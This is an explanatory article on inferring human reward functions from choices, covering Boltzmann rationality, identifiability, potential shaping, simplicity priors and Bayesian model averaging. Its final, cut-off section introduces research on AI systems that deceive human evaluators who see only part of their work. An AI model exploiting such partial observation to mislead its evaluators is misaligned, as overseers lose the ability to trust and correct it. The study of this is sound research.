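# Inferring human reward functions when the rationality assumption is uncertain, and Bayesian averaging across models of human choice

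## Why does inferring a reward from choices need an assumption about rationality?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, after economists had spent decades on the same problem under other names. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that the fields arrived at much the same mathematics. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers care about in a route. Recommendations based on the inferred preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

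The record of a trip does not show what the traveller wanted. Suppose a commuter drives to work on the motorway most mornings although the back road is quicker. He may enjoy the motorway, he may want to arrive early and wrongly believe the motorway is quicker, or he may take it out of habit. Each explanation fits his choices, but which road would be better for him depends on which explanation is true. To infer what he wants from the routes he takes, an observer has to assume something about how his wants lead to his choices.

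Reward inference usually assumes that people choose what is best for them, with some noise. This assumption leads to a definite answer but may well be false. A weaker assumption that allows for habit or error is easier to believe but leads only to a range of answers. In Bayesian model averaging, the observer keeps both assumptions, gives each a weight, and combines their conclusions in proportion to the weights.

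### Rewards, policies and behavioural models

A *reward function* assigns each outcome or action a number that measures how good it is for the person. A *policy* describes the person's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in every situation, but it contains no information about why they act that way. In the simplest case, with one situation and two options, the policy is a single number, the share of occasions on which the person picks the first option.

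A *behavioural model* describes how a person's reward function leads to their choices, including their biases and mistakes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines it as a function from reward functions to policies. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards through this function. The observer starts with the policy, or a sample of behaviour from it, and looks for the reward functions that the model would turn into that policy. Without a behavioural model, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since one can always make up a rule that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

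Even with better data, every method of learning rewards has to assume some link between the reward and the data, because, as *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, no type of data contains the reward function itself. The true link is complicated. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how human preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most algorithms assume a simple form of noisy optimality, and Skalse and Abate do not expect any behavioural model ever to be free of error.

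Rawat and Rust distinguish methods that infer preferences from methods that only summarise or copy behaviour, and only inferring preferences requires an assumption of rationality. A system can predict the commuter's route tomorrow from his past routes alone. The assumption is needed to infer what would be good for him, or what he would do in circumstances without precedent. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied, so past sales could not show what a tax cut would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences and used them to calculate that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher tax on petrol, would leave most citizens better off. That conclusion about welfare depends on the model they used to infer preferences from purchases.

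### Boltzmann rationality

The simplest behavioural model is perfect optimality: the person always takes the best option. One careless choice is enough to refute it. Researchers therefore usually work with *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better options are more likely and every option keeps some chance. If r(a) is the reward of option a, then

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(b)),

where the sum runs over every available option b. The number β measures how closely the choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes ever closer to picking the best option every time. In tasks with many steps, the value of an action includes the rewards that it makes available later, and that total takes the place of r(a).

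Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this formula can describe many kinds of behaviour. A demonstration is a choice among all the ways the person could have performed the task. Switching off a robot is a choice between letting it carry on and stopping it there. Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula by deriving it for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, when the observer assumes nothing else about that person. A wider margin means a lower β.

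Economists derive the same formula differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, the person always picks the best option but knows things the observer doesn't, such as having a sore back or a passenger to collect. These hidden reasons make the choices look random to the observer. If the hidden part of the reward follows a particular bell-like distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. A low β may therefore mean that the person chooses carelessly or that the observer is missing most of the reasons.

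With two options, A and B, the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))).

Write Δ for the reward difference r(A) − r(B). Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B gives the odds, and the logarithm of the odds has a very simple form:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = β·Δ.

With β = 1, the person picks A half of the time when the reward difference Δ is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. An observer who accepts the equation and knows β can invert it to calculate Δ from how often the person picks A. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these frequencies, so they depend only on the difference. Because β and Δ appear only as a product, the choices alone don't determine the scale of the reward.

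Developers of language models use the two-option formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method as one component of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. People pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the differences between its scores make those picks likely. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This assumes that the picks reflect what people want, apart from Boltzmann noise.

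### What more data can settle and what it cannot

An observer who sees A chosen 73 times out of 100 will estimate the log-odds of A at about 1, with a standard error of roughly 0.23. After 10,000 choices with the same share of As, the standard error falls to about 0.02. This *estimation error* comes from the finite sample, and the observer can make it as small as they like by watching more choices.

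A *lack of identification* is a different kind of ignorance, which more data of the same sort cannot reduce. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with drawing the formal distinction in 1949. Koopmans proposed asking what would remain unknown if the observer already knew the exact probability distribution behind the data. Manski illustrates this with missing answers. To put figures on it, suppose that a fifth of the people in a survey never reply to a yes-or-no question, and that half of those who do reply answer yes. The share of yes in the whole population could then be anything from 40% to 60%. A survey ten times as large would leave the same range, because a fifth of the people would still not reply. Assuming that those people resemble everybody else would narrow the range, but the replies provide no evidence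 for that assumption.

Unlimited choice data would reveal a person's *choice probabilities*, meaning how often they choose each option in each situation, and nothing more. Econometricians call such a quantity the reduced-form parameter. Because an estimate of these probabilities can get arbitrarily close to the truth with enough observations, studies of identification, including *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022), treat them as known. Anything else an observer concludes about the person's reward comes from the behavioural model.

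Given a behavioural model and the true choice probabilities, the *identified set* contains every reward function that the model allows. In a *point-identified model*, the set holds a single reward function once the observer has fixed a scale and a zero point. In a *set-identified model*, it holds many, however long the observer watches. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) notes that, for a broad class of economic models, all of the statistical uncertainty about an identified set is uncertainty about the choice probabilities. More data therefore locate the set's boundaries more precisely but don't rule out any of the reward functions inside it.

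A wide set can still be useful, because it may rule out a great deal and observers who disagree about the stronger assumptions can both accept it. Manski describes this trade-off as the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that an inference becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He also thinks researchers adopt strong assumptions too easily, because colleagues reward striking findings and the public wants simple answers. In his view, an observer who ends up with a wide set should report it.

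### Prior, posterior and the average over models

The Bayesian approach represents an observer's beliefs as probabilities. Suppose the observer accepts Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and starts with a *prior* that gives Δ = 1 and Δ = −1 a probability of one half each. The person then picks A, which had a 73% chance if Δ is 1 and a 27% chance if Δ is −1. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that pick, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The resulting *posterior* probability that Δ = 1 is 73%, and it rises to 88% if the person picks A again. Jeon and colleagues treat every piece of human feedback to a robot this way, as evidence that shifts the robot's beliefs about the reward.

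Every step of that calculation used the Boltzmann formula, so the posterior is conditional on the formula being right. An observer who doubts it can treat the behavioural model itself as one more unknown, with a prior probability for each candidate. This is *Bayesian model averaging*:

p(Δ | data) = Σ p(Δ | M, data) · p(M | data), where p(M | data) is proportional to p(data | M) · p(M).

The observer works out the posterior for Δ under each model M, multiplies it by that model's posterior probability, and adds up the results. By Bayes' rule, a model's posterior probability is its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data, rescaled so that the models' probabilities sum to 1. If one model has posterior probability 0.6 and gives a 90% probability that A is better, and the other has posterior probability 0.4 and gives 50%, the averaged probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or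 74%.

Statisticians have long used this method for models that each give a definite answer. *Uncertain identification* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella, 2022) extended it to mixtures in which some models determine the quantity of interest and others only bound it. The paper's applications come from economics, such as estimating how a rise in interest rates affects output, where researchers have disagreed for decades about which assumptions to impose. The same formula applies when one behavioural model determines a reward and another only narrows it down.

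### One person and two models

Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time, and an observer has watched long enough to be sure of that figure. The log-odds of picking A are then about 1. The observer is considering two behavioural models.

Under model P, choices reflect reward alone, with β = 1. The log-odds equal Δ, so Δ = 1. The model is point-identified, and it implies that A is better for the person than B.

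Under model S, something besides reward also affects the choice, such as habit or how noticeable A is. Let η be this effect, positive when it favours A, and suppose the observer knows only that it lies between −2 and 2. The log-odds now equal Δ + η, so Δ = 1 − η. Model S is therefore set-identified, because Δ can be anything from −1 to 3. If η is 2, B is better than A by one unit, and the person mostly picks the worse option. If η is −2, A is better by three units, and the person likes A far more than their choices suggest.

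In practice the observer has only a sample of choices. Under P, the estimate of Δ is 1 ± about 0.45 (a 95% interval) with 100 choices, and 1 ± about 0.04 with 10,000. Under S, the ends of the range converge to −1 and 3 at the same rate, so the range stays four units wide however large the sample is.

An observer who relies on P can clearly conclude that A is better, but that conclusion is no longer justified if habit plays a large part. An observer who relies on S cannot tell which option is better. Giacomini and colleagues describe the same problem in economics, where findings that rest on the strong assumption look fragile and findings without it are often too vague to use. They propose averaging as a compromise. Someone who thinks P is more likely than S, but is not certain, might give P a weight of 0.6 and S a weight of 0.4. The resulting conclusion would be less fragile than P's and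 narrower than S's. Does weighting P and S this way reliably protect against being wrong about how people choose?

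## What do choices reveal if the rationality assumption is true?

Model P gave a single answer in the example of A and B because the observer had assumed β = 1 and because picking A or B had no further consequences. Many choices, such as a move, a job or a course of study, change what a person can choose later. In such cases, an observer who correctly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational may still be unable to recover her reward function, even after watching her forever. Researchers who call such a reward "fully identified" have added an assumption or another kind of data.

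### From choices to action values

Take a person who passes through a series of *states* and picks an action in each. Action a in state s brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). She values later rewards less, multiplying them by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of waiting. The *action value* Q(s, a) is what the action is worth to her once its consequences count:

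Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

V(s′) is the value of being in state s′. In the economists' version of the model, it equals (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β·Q(s′, b)). This is a little more than the largest Q(s′, b), because her hidden reasons will sometimes make a different action better.

Her choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula with Q in place of the reward, so the log-odds between two actions take the same form as they did for A and B:

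ln( P(a | s) / P(b | s) ) = β · ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ).

So the choices fix differences between action values within a state, multiplied by β, and nothing more.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observed choices don't provide enough information to determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are n·k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state. Cao and colleagues also prove that the choices leave all n missing numbers undetermined, because for any values V assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed choices.

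### Two explanations of the same choices

Suppose a woman lives either in town or at the coast, and each month she stays where she is or moves. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Her reward is 1 for a month at the coast and 0 for a month in town, with no penalty for moving. Solving the equations gives V(coast) − V(town) = 1. The log-odds in favour of the coast are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she picks it 71% of the time wherever she is now.

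A different reward function produces the same behaviour. Give each state an arbitrary number Φ(s) and define

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Φ(s′).

This change is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that it does not change choices. The proof starts by supposing that every action value in state s rises by Φ(s). V(s) then rises by Φ(s) too, which adds γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Φ(s′) to the future term in the equation for Q. The shaped reward subtracts the same amount, so the supposition satisfies the equation. Since all the action values in a state rise by the same amount, their differences are unchanged. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the converse result that, for a fixed β, discount factor and transition rule, any two reward functions that produce the same choices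 differ by a shaping term.

With Φ(town) = 0 and Φ(coast) = −10, the numbers are these:

| Where she is | What she picks | Reward if she likes living at the coast | Reward after shaping | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Stay | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Town | Move | 0 | 9 | 71% |
| Coast | Stay | 1 | 0 | 71% |
| Coast | Move | 1 | −9 | 29% |

After shaping, she does not care where she lives, but she loves moving to the coast and hates moving back. The move to the coast has a reward of 9, and waiting a month only reduces it to 8.1. The difference of 0.9 gives the same log-odds as before, so she still puts off the move 29% of the time. More months of data would never favour either explanation.

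### What removes the ambiguity

Economists usually supply the missing numbers by declaring the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. Kang sets out why this is enough. Let the anchor's reward be 0 and β be 1. The equation for Q then says that the anchor is worth γ · Σ p(s′ | s, anchor) · V(s′), and the Boltzmann formula says that it is worth V(s) + ln P(anchor | s). Setting the two equal gives

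V(s) = γ · Σ p(s′ | s, anchor) · V(s′) − ln P(anchor | s).

Only V is unknown here. There is one equation per state, and the equations have a single solution because γ is below 1. The observer can calculate the anchor's action value from V, then use the log-odds to get all the other action values, and calculate the rewards from the action values.

For the woman at the coast, with staying put as the anchor, the equations give V(town) = 12.4 and V(coast) = 3.4, and rewards of 0, 9, 0 and −9, as in the shaped column. If she in fact likes living at the coast, the observer has fitted her choices perfectly but wrongly concluded that she is indifferent to where she lives. Another convention sets the average reward in each state to a known figure, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that this too selects a single reward function. With an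 average of 0, each choice of the coast is worth 0.45 to her and each choice of the town −0.45, so this convention infers a different reward function from the same choices.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is fair if the observer only wants to explain choices in the present environment. But Rawat and Rust call the anchor "far from innocuous", and they are right once anyone reads the rewards as a description of what is good for the person choosing.

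Some anchors are believable. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction. The anchor there is the choice to stop reading, which is given a payoff of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests that in medicine, separate records of how patients fared under standard care could supply the average reward, so the normalisation would be based on data.

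We can also identify the reward by restricting what it depends on. If the woman's reward depends only on where she lives and not on what she picks, the only remaining explanation for her choices is that she likes the coast, and her reward is determined up to a constant. Whether this works in general depends on how actions connect the states, and Rawat and Rust report that Kim and colleagues worked out such a condition in 2021. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that trains one network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, relies on the same restriction. Its developers trained a four-legged artificial ant and then disabled two of its legs. A policy from an older imitation method failed completely, but the reward from the new method let the ant learn to crawl. According to Kang's analysis, however, the guarantee requires deterministic transitions, a well-connected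 set of states and exact convergence, as well as a reward that ignores actions. If the woman dislikes packing boxes, her reward depends on her actions and the last condition fails.

The remaining remedy is to watch the same person under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that choices under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different transition rules, determine the reward up to a constant. To see why, suppose as an extreme case that the woman chooses one last time and doesn't care what happens after that month, so γ is effectively 0. If she likes living at the coast, both actions bring the same reward and she picks at random. If she likes the move itself, going to the coast brings 9 more reward than the other action, and she chooses it more than 99.9% of the time.

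*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the exact condition for "sufficiently different" as the requirement that no change to the reward, apart from a constant, counts as potential shaping in both environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the two sets of choices as coming from two experts with the same reward function. This may be reasonable for robots that copy skilled operators, but it is harder to find two people who differ in patience and want exactly the same things.

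### Scale

None of these remedies separates β from the size of the reward, because the two still affect choices only through their product, as with A and B. The coast may be worth 1 to a person with β = 1, or 10 to a person whose choices are much noisier, with β = 0.1, and both pick it 71% of the time.

Not knowing the scale of the rewards does little harm as long as β is constant, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the ranking of actions, policies or gambles. The observer can tell that the coast is better for her, and that the gain is three times as large as the gain from some other improvement, but cannot express how much she would lose in units that also apply to other people. The scale does matter if β varies between questions, or if the observer wants to add rewards from two behavioural models that may not share a unit.

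### Which uses tolerate which ambiguity

An observer rarely needs the whole reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a test for whether partial knowledge is enough. Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless for a given question if every reward function consistent with the data implies the same answer. The test also shows that further processing of the data cannot resolve ambiguity that remains in the action values, because the choice probabilities are computed from those values.

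Skalse and colleagues describe ambiguities as changes to the reward that leave the data alone. Scaling and potential shaping are two of them. A further one, which they call *S′-redistribution*, appears when the reward may depend on where an action actually leads. The observer can then shift reward between an action's possible outcomes, provided that the average stays the same, and can assign any reward at all to outcomes that never occur. Their definitions imply the following for three common uses:

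| What the choices leave open | Best policy in the same environment | Best policy under new transition rules | Whether one state is better for her than another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same, if γ is unchanged | Can reverse |
| S′-redistribution | Same | Can change | Same, in the old environment |

The middle column shows how two results that appear to conflict can both be true. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, yet Rawat and Rust warn that rewards which fit equally well make different predictions once the transition rules change. Suppose that from now on half of the woman's attempted moves fail. If she likes living at the coast, she tries to move there 69% of the time. If she instead gets a reward of 9 only when she arrives, and loses 9 only when she actually leaves, she again tries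 69% of the time, as Ng's theorem requires. But if she gets the reward for setting out, whether or not she arrives, she tries 84% of the time. Her past choices don't show what a failed move is worth to her, because no move had ever failed before.

Advice about what she should do next is more reliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, as long as the transition rules and the discount factor stay fixed, every reward function that fits the choices gives the same difference in value between any two policies from the same starting state. When she starts in town, settling at the coast for good is worth 9 and settling in town for good is worth 0 under both explanations. When she starts at the coast, the values are 10 and 1 if she likes living there, and 0 and −9 if she likes the move. Settling at the coast is therefore worth 9 more in every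 case. Even the crude reward r(s, a) = ln P(a | s), which only restates her behaviour, would lead to the right advice once the observer has fixed β at 1.

We cannot tell from her choices, however many we observe, whether changing where she starts would help her. Suppose a relative could place her at the coast without her having to move. She gains 1 if she likes living there, but loses 9 if she likes the move itself, because she has missed it.

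Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) likewise found that some economic predictions depend on the normalisation, while others do not, even though the reward remains unidentified. The predicted response to a bonus of known size for an action is one that does not depend on the normalisation. The bonus adds the same amount to each candidate reward, so the candidates still differ only by shaping and imply the same response. However, the bonus has to be in the same units as the reward, which brings back the problem of scale.

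### What the results assume about the person

All of this assumes that the observer knows p and γ, and that the person has correct beliefs about what follows from her actions. Economists call the second assumption *rational expectations*. It is a strong assumption, and the commuter who wrongly thinks the motorway is quicker violates it. Sometimes an observer can instead assume what a person wants and infer her beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win and used the choice of serve to infer what each player believed about his chances. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that an observer can determine the discount factors along with the reward by watching experts with different planning horizons.

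The person must also know what she wants. Someone who thinks two aims are equally likely to be right, and who cannot learn more, acts just like someone who gives each aim half the weight. But the two people would want different help if new information turned up.

A person's wants may also change over time, which adds a new set of missing numbers at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the possibilities by looking for the reward function that explains the choices with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeps the reward constant for as long as that fits the choices, and starts a new period when no constant reward fits. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes, still assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational throughout. Choosing the fewest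 changes reflects a preference for simple explanations, and the choices cannot confirm that the person's wants really changed so seldom.

Shaping terms cancel from one step to the next only because the person discounts each step by the same γ. Behavioural research suggests that people instead discount hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and more gently later on. Skalse and Abate's paper on non-exponential discounting shows that such people's choices generally do not contain enough information about the reward to determine even which policy would be best.

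## What do choices reveal under a weaker assumption, or none?

Even if the observer correctly assumes that the woman choosing between town and the coast is Boltzmann-rational, her choices do not fully determine her reward function. Without that assumption, her reward function is far more ambiguous, and how much the observer can rule out depends on what they assume instead, such as that she sometimes overlooks things.

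### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's reward function without knowing how rational that person is. They assume, as is usual in studies of identification, that the observer already knows the person's policy and the environment exactly. They also assume that the policy picks one action in each situation and that every reward lies between −1 and 1. The observer then looks for pairs of a behavioural model and a reward function that together produce the policy.

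Their first theorem shows that for any reward function and any policy, some behavioural model leads from the reward function to the policy. A model that produces the policy whatever the reward is enough to prove this. So the commuter on the motorway may want to arrive early, want to arrive late, or want nothing at all. The theorem also shows that any behavioural model capable of producing the policy does so for at least one reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out only the behavioural models that could never produce it.

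Watching the person under other conditions, which can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, doesn't help here. However the commuter behaves on new roads or with a new deadline, a model that ignores the reward can produce that behaviour too. Nor does it help to be a Bayesian. The probability of a policy π given a reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over behavioural models p. Until the observer supplies the prior P(p), there is no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule.

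Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by *regret*, the gap between the total reward of the best policy and that of the policy actually followed. They apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy an assistant follows on the person's behalf, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. The largest regret, D, occurs under some reward function R. Since any reward function fits the person's behaviour, −R fits as well. When the assistant's regret under R is added to its regret under −R, the rewards its own policy earns cancel out, leaving the gap between the best and worst policies under R, which is D. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be D/2 or more.

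Suppose an assistant must pick A or B for someone. Under R, A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, and under −R the values are swapped. Always picking A risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in either case, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret. An assistant that considers R far more likely than −R can pick A and expect much less regret, but it cannot have learned from the person's behaviour that R is more likely.

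### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The main claim of Armstrong and Mindermann is that this preference, which rescues many other kinds of inference from similar theorems, fails here. They start from three pairs that fit every policy π, whoever the person is:

| Behavioural model | Reward function | What the pair implies about the commuter |
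|---|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and drives from habit |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He wants each thing he does for its own sake |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He hates each thing he does and never fails to do it |

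None of these pairs is useful to an assistant. If the first is correct, nothing could help the commuter; if the second is correct, he needs no help; and if the third is correct, the assistant should stop him from doing whatever he is doing.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A program for any pair that produces π can be turned into a program for π by adding one instruction, which applies the behavioural model to the reward function. So no such pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for π. But adding a few lines to a program for π is enough to output any of the three pairs in the table. The complexity of all three is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest pair that produces π.

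A second argument concerns the true pair of behavioural model p and reward function R. Every p has a reversed model −p, which treats a reward function the way p treats its negative, so −p and −R produce the same policy as p and R. The commuter may like arriving early and plan sensibly, or he may hate arriving early and plan backwards. Reversing both parts adds only a few bits to the program. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each additional bit, so if the reversal adds three bits, the observer's odds are eight to one that the commuter wants what he seems to want. More observation would not change those odds, because the two pairs predict the same behaviour.

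The remaining step, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove, is that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about where people go wrong, is more complex than the pairs in the table. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable behavioural model would have to include figures for effects like this one. It would also have to settle questions people disagree on. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a 1974 study disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

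### Objections to the argument

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language used the symbol "0" for the true pair, the true pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their results to languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as applying a model to a reward function or picking the largest number from a list. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. The objection works only for a language with human psychology built into it, and choosing such a language already involves an assumption about people.

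A better objection from critics is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A physicist divides the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws. One can always cheat by pairing an empty start with a "law" that lists every event, and this pair is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the history itself. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. The critics add that if behaviour really does come from wants and plans, the true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The evidence about chocolate and wine shows that the true pair is long, but not that something else is shorter.

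This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but the analogy with physics is weaker. Physicists can test their theories by prediction, whereas all the pairs predict the commuter's behaviour perfectly, and the assistant needs to know how that behaviour divides into wants and planning. It is also doubtful that a brain has separate parts for the two. If it doesn't, the shortest description of a person will not contain the division, and the observer will have to add it. The reversed pair remains a candidate whether or not the conjecture is true. Forbidding the three pairs in the table would take only a few bits, but slightly altered versions would take their place. An observer who kept forbidding them one by one would end up describing the right answer by hand.

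The theorems cover only behaviour, and an observer might have other evidence. They could ask the commuter what he wants, but his answer is more behaviour, and believing it means assuming that he is sincere and knows his own mind. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete model of the brain would help, and guessed that the observer would still need a rule for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases in the model. That seems right, since the model would not label them. But it would let the observer rule out more interpretations with modest assumptions. For instance, an observer willing to assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs could discard many ways of labelling the model's parts.

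People often agree about what others want. The theorems apply to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. An observer could use these to decide how much weight to give each behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest. An observer who relies on shared judgements will also inherit people's disagreements, but those matter less when interpreting an obvious driving mistake than when interpreting a choice between gambles.

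### When attention varies

A common reason to doubt Boltzmann rationality is that people don't notice everything that matters to them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this to the Bradley–Terry model. For a comparison between A and B,

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = η + β·Δ.

Here Δ is the reward difference as the person would judge it after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, now measures attention and can differ between comparisons. The *default* η covers whatever favours A regardless of its reward, such as its position on the screen. Model P from the earlier example sets β = 1 and η = 0. Model S keeps β = 1 and lets η take any value between −2 and 2.

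The idea comes from the economic theory of *rational inattention*, in which a person gives up some reward to get information and gets only as much as seems worthwhile. If κ is the reward given up per unit of information, the theory implies that the log-odds, for a given set of facts, equal the reward difference divided by κ, plus a prior tendency. Attention is then 1/κ. Xing treats the equation for η and β as a convenient approximation motivated by this result, not as a consequence of it.

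Under this model, an even split between two options can mean that they are equally good or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. For example, a reader comparing two answers from a language model may pick each one half of the time because the answers are equally useful, or because one contains a serious error that takes an hour to find. A reward model based on Bradley–Terry assigns a reward difference of zero in both cases.

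Choices alone cannot separate attention, default and reward. Xing's proof is very short in the case of two options. Let ℓ be the log-odds that the observer has measured. Pick any reward difference Δ and any attention β, and set η = ℓ − β·Δ. The equation then holds, so these values explain the choices perfectly. When a person picks A 73% of the time, ℓ is about 1, and all of the following fit:

| Attention β | Default η | Reward difference Δ |
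|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | Any number |

With more options, the observer can pick any list of rewards and then choose a separate default for each pair in the same way. Choices among three or more options may reveal that attention varies, and in that case fitting the ordinary Boltzmann model can rank the options wrongly. But no pattern of choices separates the three quantities. A prior over rewards doesn't solve the problem either, because the explanations fit the choices equally well, so their relative probabilities are the same in the posterior as in the prior.

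The result depends heavily on the default. If the observer knows that η = 0, then ℓ = β·Δ, and a person who picks A more often than B must find A better, though by an unknown amount. An even split is still uninformative about Δ, because β may be 0, in which case Δ could be anything.

Even when the observer knows β and there is no default, each choice reveals little if attention is low, because the information in a choice falls with the square of β. Xing's lower bound implies that to tell whether Δ is 1 or −1 with at most a 5% chance of error, an observer needs at least 4 choices when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1.

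An observer who can bound the default's effect can sometimes tell which option is better for a person without knowing how much attention she paid. Suppose, as in model S, that η lies between −2 and 2. If she picks A 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, so β·Δ lies between −1 and 3. Because β may be tiny, Δ could be any number, positive or negative. If she picks A 95% of the time, the log-odds are about 2.9, which is more than the default can account for, so A must be better for her. The same is true whenever she picks A more than about 88% of the time, because the log-odds are then above 2.

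An observer who can change the conditions of choice can learn more. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, prove that choices can determine the main components of a rational-inattention model, even if the observer doesn't know what the person believed beforehand. Their result requires enough observed variation in the circumstances. It also requires *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that a given circumstance affects one part of the model but not another. They find that very little can be learned without such restrictions.

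In the equation for A and B, suppose that adding a bonus worth 1 to A changes neither the default nor the attention. If the log-odds rise from 1 to 1.5, then β must be 0.5. That still leaves η + 0.5·Δ = 1, which any Δ can satisfy with a suitable η. Now suppose the person has more time, and the same bonus test gives β = 1, while the log-odds without a bonus are 3. Then η + Δ = 3, and solving the two equations gives Δ = 4 and η = −1. This reward difference is four times what would have been inferred under model P. The result depends on the assumption that extra time doesn't alter the default, which the choices cannot confirm.

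### When evaluators see only part of what happened

A person can pay full attention and still lack the facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who train an AI system by comparing pieces of its work but see only some of what it did. They assume that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational about what the work appears to be worth. Let G(s) be the total reward of a sequence of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the evaluator gives to s after observing o. The evaluator then compares observations by their expected total reward,

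Ḡ(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s).

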